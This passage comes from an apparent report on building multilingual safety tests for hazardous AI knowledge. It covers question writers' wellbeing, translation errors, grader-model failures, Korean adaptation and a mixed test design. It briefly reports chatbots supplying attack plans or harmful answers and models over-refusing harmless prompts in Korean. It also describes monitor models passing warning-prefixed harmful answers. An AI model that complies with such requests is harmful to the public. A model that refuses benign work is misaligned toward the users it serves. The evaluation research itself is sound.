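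Pendse and colleagues offer no new data, and some of their comparisons are with people whose work is very different from a desk job, such as soldiers who have killed in war. They acknowledge that participants in an early Anthropic red-teaming study felt positive about their tasks. Their argument makes mental strain plausible for question writers, but it doesn't show how common or severe it is.

The strain may well differ from a moderator's. A specialist can tell when a chatbot's description of a weapon is accurate, whereas a lay red-teamer can assume it is probably nonsense. A moderator can close a video, but a specialist who invented a scenario can't forget how it works. She may also worry for years that her answer key will leak. But many specialists work every day on defending against dangerous pathogens, and may find a test question no more disturbing than their usual work. These are inferences,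 and a survey of even a few dozen writers would be better evidence.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, told the New York Times in April 2026 about a chatbot that an AI company had hired him to test before its release. According to La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, he was in his home office one night when the chatbot set out a plan for an attack with a notorious pathogen, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head. SFist quotes him as saying that the chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", with a cunning he found "chilling".

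Relman was distressed by a text that he had the knowledge to judge. He thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot. This is a single account with no sign of lasting harm, and he was testing a model rather than writing questions. Still, it suggests that marking answers could be harder on people than writing questions, because a writer can decide how far to take an idea but a marker has to read whatever the model produces. In a small language, the same few people may do both jobs.

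The design of the test probably also affects the strain on writers. Someone writing about a failed laboratory procedure can treat it as ordinary work without picturing a victim, while someone covering a whole attack, including the choice of target, has to think like the attacker throughout. Proxy questions may therefore protect the writer as well as the information, though nobody seems to have tested this.

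### Problems particular to small languages

The first problem is that a small group has no spare writers. If four writers each agree to produce 50 questions and one drops out, the others have to write about 67 each. Knowing this makes it harder for any of them to leave. Zhang and colleagues found a related concern in red-teaming, where people whose skills or backgrounds are rare on a team may end up with extra work. Their evidence comes from interviews about diversity in general, so applying it to language is an inference.

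Pendse et al. review research in which moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress. A Turkish-speaking virologist who works alone in Boston may have no colleague on the project who speaks Turkish, and she can't discuss the project with anyone outside it.

Professional help may be just as hard to find. Moderators have told researchers that they avoided counselling because they feared traumatising the counsellor or thought their employer might hear about it. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, although distress may have made them worry more. No comparable evidence exists on counselling in small languages. But a writer who wants to speak Turkish with someone authorised to hear about the project will probably find nobody, and in a small émigré community the only Turkish-speaking therapist may know her family.

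Writers in a small field are easy to identify, which also discourages honest complaints. If a commissioner surveys four writers about their mental health and one reports nightmares, the others may well guess who it was. Zhang and colleagues withheld their participants' employers and specific roles to protect them. Withholding those details would not be enough to conceal the identities of four Turkish-speaking virologists, which may be one reason nobody has studied such groups.

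A writer's home government may also pressure them, either to learn what the questions cover or to punish them for helping a foreign laboratory. Freedom House, which monitors political rights, recorded more than 1,200 physical incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which governments targeted people abroad. Most victims were not scientists, and no public case seems to involve someone who wrote questions for an AI test. The risk is still plausible for émigrés with family in countries that prosecute scientists for treason.

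### Which protections are likely to help

Consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to. A workshop participant in Zhang and colleagues' study called a current job advertisement for content work "absurdly vague". A commissioner has a better reason to be vague, because it shouldn't describe its weapons questions to candidates it hasn't vetted. It can ask for consent in two stages. Before vetting, it would tell candidates whether the work involves laboratory problems or imagining attacks, and explain the secrecy and legal risks. Once they had passed, it would show them a sample and let them withdraw and still be paid for their time.

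Rotation is a standard remedy for strain, and Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers varied projects. With only four writers, moving people between threats would weaken security by showing each of them more of the test. Alternating between hazardous and harmless questions would vary the work without that exposure. The harmless questions could be the set used to check a proxy in Turkish, so the extra work wouldn't be wasted.

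Limits on hours have the best support, although the evidence is only correlational and comes from other jobs. The red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey typically worked with harmful content for 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a time, far less than most moderators. For a writer with another job, two or three short sessions a week would be manageable. The limit has to match the method of payment, because a writer paid per question has a reason to work long hours.

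Writers also need the right to refuse a topic. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be able to turn down red-teaming requests, and freelancers who hope for more work may also feel unable to refuse. If the only qualified writer in a language refuses, the test will have a gap. The commissioner should accept and report that gap, because otherwise only writers who are easy to replace would have the right to refuse.

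The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but they were not significantly less distressed overall. About 61% of participants said the services made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought their mental health had improved. People chose whether to use the services, so the figures can't show what counselling would do for everyone.

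People who have access to professional support don't always use it. All of Zhang and colleagues' survey participants had access, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee said that the wellbeing sessions weren't open to vendors' staff. Most question writers would be outside contractors of some kind, so they could be excluded too. Gillespie and colleagues warn that organisers of a public red-teaming event may have confused a lack of use with a lack of need when they took the idle on-call therapists as evidence that the event had been safe.

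A counsellor with a security clearance would be ideal for a classified project, but finding one who also speaks the writer's language is nearly impossible. Changing the contract is easier. Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may not cover a red-teamer's feelings about the work. To remove the doubt, the commissioner should state in the contract that writers may tell any doctor or counsellor that the work frightens them, keeps them awake or makes them feel guilty, as long as they leave out technical details. An independent service should provide the counselling without telling the commissioner who uses it. Under American clearance rules, seeking counselling is not by itself a reason for concern, but someone who has just been through months of vetting may not want to rely on that.

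Peer support might work better than formal counselling in a small language. The commissioner could introduce a Turkish writer to a Thai writer on the same project. The two could discuss how the work affects them, in whatever language they share, without seeing each other's questions. Pendse and colleagues propose something similar across companies, and also recommend that red-teamers use a separate computer account to separate the role from the rest of their lives. A managed laptop already gives writers that separation if they can put it away in the evening.

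Training in coping skills has limited support. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators who took part in a resilience programme at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Secondary trauma did not change significantly. Among the 131 people with all three measurements, burnout rose slightly, from 16.85 to 18.02 on a scale of 10 to 50. There was no control group, so the scores might have been the same or worse without the training. More than half of the original participants had no final measurement, and the researchers worked for the company that provided the programme.

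Tools that help moderators, such as blurred images or muted sound, don't help a writer who works with text. Prepared prompts may help more. A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that using someone else's prompts was reassuring because the red-teamer hadn't come up with them. A commissioner could similarly supply the scenario and ask the specialist only for the technical content. The brief would then reveal more, so protecting the writer would again reduce secrecy somewhat.

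Distress can appear late, so *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study of red-teaming by people who are targets of stereotypes, recommends long-term follow-up. It did not test its safeguards separately, so nobody knows which of them helped. A freelancer's support usually ends with the contract, but the duty of secrecy may last for decades. The commissioner should pay for counselling for as long as it requires secrecy. It should also promise to tell writers promptly if their questions or names leak, and give them a contact who can arrange legal help if a government makes inquiries.

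## Why evaluators turn to translated or synthetic questions, and what that costs

Evaluators can avoid most of the work of commissioning native questions by translating an English test or having a language model draft one. One reason may be the burden of vetting, legal review, secrecy and support for writers. But translation is also cheap and quick, and it lets evaluators test a model on the same questions in several languages, so they might choose it even if the subject were harmless.

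### Whether the burdens explain the choice

The Frontier Model Forum's brief comes closest to stating directly why evaluators use translated or synthetic questions. According to the brief, material outside English is scarce, which forces evaluators to make trade-offs among the four routes. Some of the existing material also lacks expert annotation. The brief discusses export controls, information hazards and security separately, without connecting them to the choice of route. Its warning about leaks is a reason to avoid translation, since two of its three examples of where leaks occur are translators and translation services.

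Annotation is missing partly because experts are scarce, so the brief supports the part of the claim about recruitment. Lee and colleagues similarly say they studied only one language pair, English and Korean, because each pair needs so much expert adaptation and annotation. That doesn't explain why they started from English prompts. Secrecy seems to have constrained them less, since they have published 791 of their 1,235 tasks with the full prompts and marking criteria.

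The clearest case of secrecy leading to synthetic text involves a safeguard rather than a test. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It built the classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Much of what the agency's specialists know about worrying questions is classified, so they gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic then tested the classifier on several hundred synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms.

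Privacy was also an obstacle, because using real conversations instead of synthetic prompts would have meant showing users' messages to a government agency. The synthetic prompts didn't replace the specialists, who had supplied the warning signs. The case shows that classification can push a developer towards synthetic text, but it comes from the one field where information can be born secret, so a company that wants Turkish questions about ordinary virology is in a different legal position.

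If the burdens of vetting and export law were the main reason evaluators avoid native questions, they should write them when the subject involves neither. The national institutes' joint tests give a rough check on this. The exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes had native speakers available but still translated prompts from existing datasets. They acknowledged that rewriting the prompts for each language and culture would be ideal, but added that even the rewritten versions would be hard to make equivalent.

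Price alone may explain why evaluators turn to translation. Lee and colleagues' translators needed 10 to 25 minutes for a task without local references, including the harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and the marking criteria. Tasks they had to adapt to Korea took 30 to 60 minutes. At $85 an hour, the average rate Mercor advertised for its experts, this comes to between $14 and $85 a task, while the Turkish baker's question cost $680, including its two reviews. The comparison understates the cost of translation because it leaves out the English originals, which somebody had already paid for, and the review of the Korean by other people, but these are unlikely to make up the difference.

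Translation is also faster. At those rates, the whole Korean set would take roughly 430 to 900 hours, so ten full-time translators could finish in a little over two weeks at most. A developer could fit that in before a release, but not a security clearance process like the Russian-trained engineer's, which ended in refusal after 23 months.

Even with more money, evaluators would still have a reason to translate questions, because they want to compare how a model behaves in different languages. To find out how Korean affects a model's behaviour, they have to change the language and keep the request the same. If two teams wrote separate questions in English and Korean, the sets would also differ in subject and difficulty, and nobody could tell which difference had changed the score.

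Another difficulty with the claim is that most of the burdens apply to a translated question as much as to a native one, so they are reasons to have no Turkish test. Discouraging such tests altogether may be their larger effect, which would help explain why most hazardous questions are in English. The institutes' decision to leave CBRN out of their joint tests may be another example, although they don't explain the decision.

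A weaker claim is therefore easier to defend. A shortage of bilingual specialists pushes evaluators towards substitutes, and secrecy probably does so in nuclear work, but evaluators would still translate plenty of tests because of price and the need for comparison. Asking evaluators what they would do with a free team of vetted native specialists would test the claim better than any of this evidence. If some would still translate, these burdens are not their reason for doing so.

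### What went wrong in translation

For their first multilingual test, the institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages, in some cases only partly, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. They tested two open models that are now old, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both were slightly less safe outside English, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The institutes were more interested in how well the method worked than in these results, and they recorded its failures in some detail.

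Translators had to leave personal names, numerals and computer code unchanged, and keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent. These rules prevent some bad translations, but they also put English names in Farsi sentences, which run from right to left. The Canadian team that handled Farsi could not tell how much this mixture had affected the answers. The team had also translated into formal Farsi, which is quite different from how people usually type to a chatbot.

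Small translation errors could change a result. One prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version spelled it "Helo", and the model refused because that isn't an English word. In another prompt, a question about handwriting, "forge" became "menyalin", which just means "copy". This made the Malay request sound more innocent than the English one, so a difference between the two answers would be weak evidence about the model's safeguards.

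Errors can also accumulate. The Telugu team worked from English translations of Japanese originals, so it inherited any mistakes in the English. Machine translation into Cantonese needed heavy correction because the software kept slipping into Mandarin. The Canadian team had used Microsoft's translator in Excel "to maintain data security", so worry about leaks affected its choice of tool but not its decision to translate.

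Even an accurately translated prompt can stop being a valid test in another country. One prompt concerned the copyright in *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team was judging the Cantonese answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot died in 1965, and by the team's reckoning his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so the prompt no longer described anything illegal.

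Most bilingual people would notice "Helo", but a hazardous item can contain errors that only a specialist would see. Suppose a question about rye bread mentions a "starter", and the translator uses "maya", the usual Turkish word for yeast. The sentence reads naturally, and a linguist comparing the versions might approve it. A baker would see that the question is now about packaged yeast and that the answer key is wrong. The joint test relied on native speakers, sometimes one per language, which was reasonable for questions about shoplifting but would not be enough for virology.

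The models didn't always answer in the language of the test. One replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts, and another replied in English to more than three quarters of the Telugu ones. Those results are some evidence of how a model would respond to a Telugu speaker, but weak evidence of what it can explain in Telugu.

### Machine marks and human marks

The institutes had a third model mark the answers and then asked people to check its marks. The model and the human checkers disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common problem was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The marking model often marked these answers as acceptable because of the warning.

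These overall rates understate the problem, because most answers were easy to mark. The Japanese institute checked 400 answers from each of two models on one of the datasets, and people judged 111 of the 800 unacceptable. The marking model agreed with people on more than 90% of the answers and never rejected one that they accepted. But it caught only 52 of the 111, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers.

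The human marks have weaknesses too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Reviewers could also see the machine's verdict before giving their own, which may have made the two agree more often.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' next exercise, a test of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. The multilingual part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Nearly all the tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute wrote ten for the exercise. The institutes kept the machine's verdicts on a separate sheet.

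Translating the agents' tools caused a new kind of error. Suppose an agent has to look up "çavdar" (rye) in a recipe database, but the translator left the database entry as "rye". The search fails, and the agent seems unable to do a task it could have done. Mismatches like this sometimes broke the tools in the joint test despite manual checks. Agents also failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so mismatches were not the only cause of failure. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern of safety across languages, and they warn that uneven translation made the results less reliable.

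Two models marked the agents' work. Depending on the language, the first disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the second in 23% to 41%, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers, so a single correction for leniency would make the Mandarin scores less accurate. Hiding the machine's verdicts may account for some of the increase in disagreement, but the tasks and models also differed.

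Neither exercise covered CBRN in any language. In a CBRN test, the human marker would also have to know whether the answer was scientifically right, which is the hardest part of checking a hazardous translation.

### What adaptation to Korea changed

Lee and colleagues designed their benchmark, ROK-FORTRESS, to separate the effect of a language from the effect of a setting. They divided the tasks into 565 with no local references and 670 that mention particular places, institutions or events. The first group has an English and a Korean version. The second has four versions:

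| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | The original | Adapted, but kept in English |
| Korean | Translated only | Adapted and translated |

Translators adapted tasks by using a guide to replace American institutions, places and public figures with Korean ones of similar role and scale. They then translated each task into Korean and back into English to check that the request hadn't changed. Contributors could not use AI tools to write prompts. They had to opt in to sensitive content, and the project gave them wellness resources. Korean policy experts decided how heavily to weight each kind of harm.

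A bakery could adapt a question in the same way if it asked whether a rival might copy its loaf from a supermarket in Ohio. A plain Turkish translation keeps the supermarket in Ohio, while the adapted version moves it to Izmir and replaces the American food-labelling rules with Turkish ones.

Changing the tasks' setting from American to Korean lowered the models' harm scores by about 4.5 points out of 100 on average, and by 5.1 on the CBRN and explosives tasks. The effect of the Korean language was more than twice as large. With the Korean setting, all 14 models scored lower when prompted in English, and 11 scored lower when prompted in Korean. Translating the tasks into Korean without adapting the setting would therefore have made most models look slightly more harmful.

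Adaptation also changed the apparent effect of language for a few models. For K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, both developed in Korea, the drop in harm from English to Korean was 7 to 8 points smaller when the setting was Korean. A test that only translated American scenarios would have overstated how much more cautious these two models become in Korean. Llama 4 showed a smaller effect that was not significant under a stricter statistical test, and the models as a group showed no clear pattern.

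A lower harm score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. Some models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless counterparts in Korean as in English, so part of the improvement came from a general reluctance to answer. The adaptation may also have made the red-teamers' tricks less effective, as translation seems to have done.

Other Korean projects found the opposite. Lee and colleagues discuss CAGE, which used a language model to generate culturally adapted prompts and found that these succeeded more often than direct translations. KSAFE-MM, which combines text with images, also found that prompts grounded in Korean culture succeeded more often. Its team wrote new requests about sensitive Korean subjects instead of swapping names in American ones. This hints that locally conceived questions expose weaknesses that adapted ones miss, but the comparison can't confirm this because the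 images, harm categories and scoring differed too.

Swapping names doesn't change the idea behind the question. The Korean tasks show how models respond to threats that American red-teamers thought of, with the setting changed to Korea, so the tasks miss local knowledge just as plain translations do.

Marking was also harder in Korean. Lee and colleagues tried thousands of three-model marking panels and scored them on a scale where 1.0 means a panel caught every harm without a false alarm. The best panel for the original English scored 0.882, but only 0.754 on the adapted Korean version. An evaluator who chose a marker in English and reused it in Korean would lose accuracy on CBRN and explosives, which was the hardest subject for the marking models and the one where accuracy matters most.

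### Questions drafted by a model

SOSBench (2025) shows how evaluators can generate large numbers of hazardous prompts. Jiang, Ma and colleagues started with laws and regulations that name dangerous substances and activities, and used language models to expand these into 3,000 prompts in six fields, including chemistry, biology and pharmacology. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to about half of the prompts and DeepSeek-R1 to about four fifths. Both models are now old, and the scores measure how willing a model is to answer, not whether its answers would work.

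Basing test questions on regulations limits the hazard, because the government has already published the names of the substances. It could also help in other languages. Turkey's control lists, for example, give the official Turkish names, so a Turkish version would not depend on a translator's guess. But regulations list what officials already worry about, and a test built from them will probably miss a danger described only in a recent Turkish journal.

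The provider of a model used to draft questions may see the whole set. Lee and colleagues banned AI tools for their main prompts but used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to reduce all 1,235 to one or two plain sentences each. A model checked the drafts up to three times, and people then reviewed them. This shows that a commercial model will sometimes do such work, but it also means that Google, whose models were being tested, received the core of every request in the set.

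Other models refuse some requests. When Lee and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.5 as a marker, it was among the most accurate but marked only 77.4% of the cases and declined the rest. If a model drafting questions writes the mild ones but declines the severe ones, the finished set will be too mild, and the evaluator may not notice unless someone records the refusals.

Running an open model on the evaluator's own computers would keep the questions from an outside provider, but such a model may write poor Turkish or get the science wrong. A drafting model can't reliably write an answer key that depends on information it lacks, so it is least useful for testing whether a newer model can answer more, or whether Turkish sources contain something that English ones lack. A specialist still has to check each key. If the model drafts 1,000 questions and reviewers keep 100, the specialist has also read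 the 900 rejected ones, and the commissioner has to protect those too.

LinguaSafe, which Ning, Gu and colleagues released in 2025, combines translated, adapted and native-source material in about 45,000 entries across 12 languages, from Hungarian to Malay. They found that safety varied considerably between subjects and languages, even among languages with similar amounts of text available for training. Mixing sources gives a benchmark more natural material than translation alone. But if one language relies more on native sources than another, the sources may explain part of the difference between their scores. Reporting results separately for each type of source would help.

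### What each route removes and what it moves

Translating an existing question saves evaluators the work of inventing one. The translated question is still hazardous and still needs legal review, and the translator must be vetted too. Evaluators also still need to find a bilingual specialist, but this is easier because checking a question takes less time than writing one, so each specialist can cover more questions.

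Native collection has the least evidence behind it. Evaluators might gather exam questions, manuals or forum posts that Turkish speakers have already written. If the sources are truly public, the legal review is lighter and nobody has to imagine an attack. But somebody has to find and judge the material, and picking out the useful parts can direct attention to them. A model may also have trained on the exact text.

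The ratings in this table are judgements, and they assume that a specialist checks the finished items.

| Route | Hazard exposure | Legal burden | Cost | Strain | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native authoring | Few copies, but may put obscure knowledge in writing | Full review of writers, reviewers and transfers | Highest | Highest, because writers imagine the harm | Best for local knowledge, hard to compare across languages |
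| Native collection | Low per item if public, but selection draws attention | Lighter if the source is public | Moderate, mostly for searching | Mostly reading | Natural language, but patchy and possibly contaminated |
| Translation | Same facts, more copies and readers | Same as the original, plus the translator | Low | Lower, but translators still read the harm | Good for comparison, blind to local knowledge |
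| Transcreation | As for translation, plus real local targets | As for translation, and local secrecy law may apply | Two to three times translation | Higher if the setting is the translator's own country | Realistic setting, imported threat |
| Synthetic generation | A provider may see every draft, and rejects pile up | Depends on the provider's location and on unpredictable output | Cheap to draft, expensive to check | Less imagining, more reading | Limited by what the drafting model knows |

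The emotional strain also shifts to translators and reviewers. Translators don't have to invent an attack, but they may have to picture it in their own city. Knowing that a machine came up with the synthetic drafts may help reviewers, but they have more of them to read.

### A mixed design

An evaluator can translate most of a test and have the rest written directly in the target language to measure what translation gets wrong. Suppose the bakery has 300 English questions about rye bread, none of which reveals its secret, and four Turkish bakers who can write new ones.

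1. A translator adapts all 300 questions for Turkey, and a bilingual baker checks them. This is the core.
2. The bakery picks 60 of the 300 at random. For each one, a Turkish baker receives the topic and the intended difficulty, but not the English text, and writes a new question from Turkish sources.
3. The bakers write 20 more questions about techniques that the English set doesn't cover.
4. The bakery keeps all 80 native questions private and runs them less often than the core.

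Suppose the chatbot gets 75% of the core right in English and 60% in Turkish, an apparent gap of 15 points. On the 60 paired topics, it gets 36 of the translated questions right (60%) and 42 of the native ones (70%), so the translated questions seem to understate its ability by 10 points. Adding those 10 points to the core score gives an estimate of 70% in Turkish, 5 points below English.

The precision of this correction depends on how often the two questions in a pair give different results. If the chatbot gets only the native question right in eight pairs, and only the translated one right in two, the 95% margin on the 10-point difference is also about 10 points, so the bias could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The 60 native questions alone would give the same 70% estimate with a margin of about 12 points, so the core adds little precision. It is useful for comparing Turkish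 with English and other languages, and for testing new models cheaply.

The correction is also valid only if the native questions are as difficult as the translated ones. If the Turkish bakers wrote easier questions, the chatbot would do better on them for a reason unrelated to translation. Having other bakers answer both sets would reveal a difference in difficulty, but in a small language there may be no other bakers available. The bakery could at least ask the four writers to rate the difficulty of one another's questions, though each of them would then see more of the test.

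The other 20 questions need a separate score because nothing in the core corresponds to them. Suppose the chatbot gets 12 right in Turkish but only 4 when the bakery asks them in English. That would suggest it has learned something from Turkish sources that an English test would miss. In a hazardous subject, this comparison requires creating an English copy of the most sensitive questions, so the evaluator might do it only if the Turkish score is worrying.

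Each core question takes an hour to adapt and half an hour for a specialist to check, so at $85 an hour the core costs about $38,000. The 80 native questions cost about $54,000 at the earlier figure of $680 each. The total of roughly $93,000 is less than half the $204,000 for 300 native questions, before vetting and legal advice. Each baker writes 20 questions, which takes about 120 hours, or around six months at five hours a week.

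For a test about weapons, the core would consist of proxy questions, and the private set would need all the protections of a full commission. The design requires fewer native questions, but evaluators still have to find, vet and support the people who write them. The bias may also be different for more dangerous knowledge than for the proxies. An evaluator should check the bias again when a very different model appears, and shouldn't apply the correction for Turkish to Thai, since the errors in the joint tests varied so much between languages.
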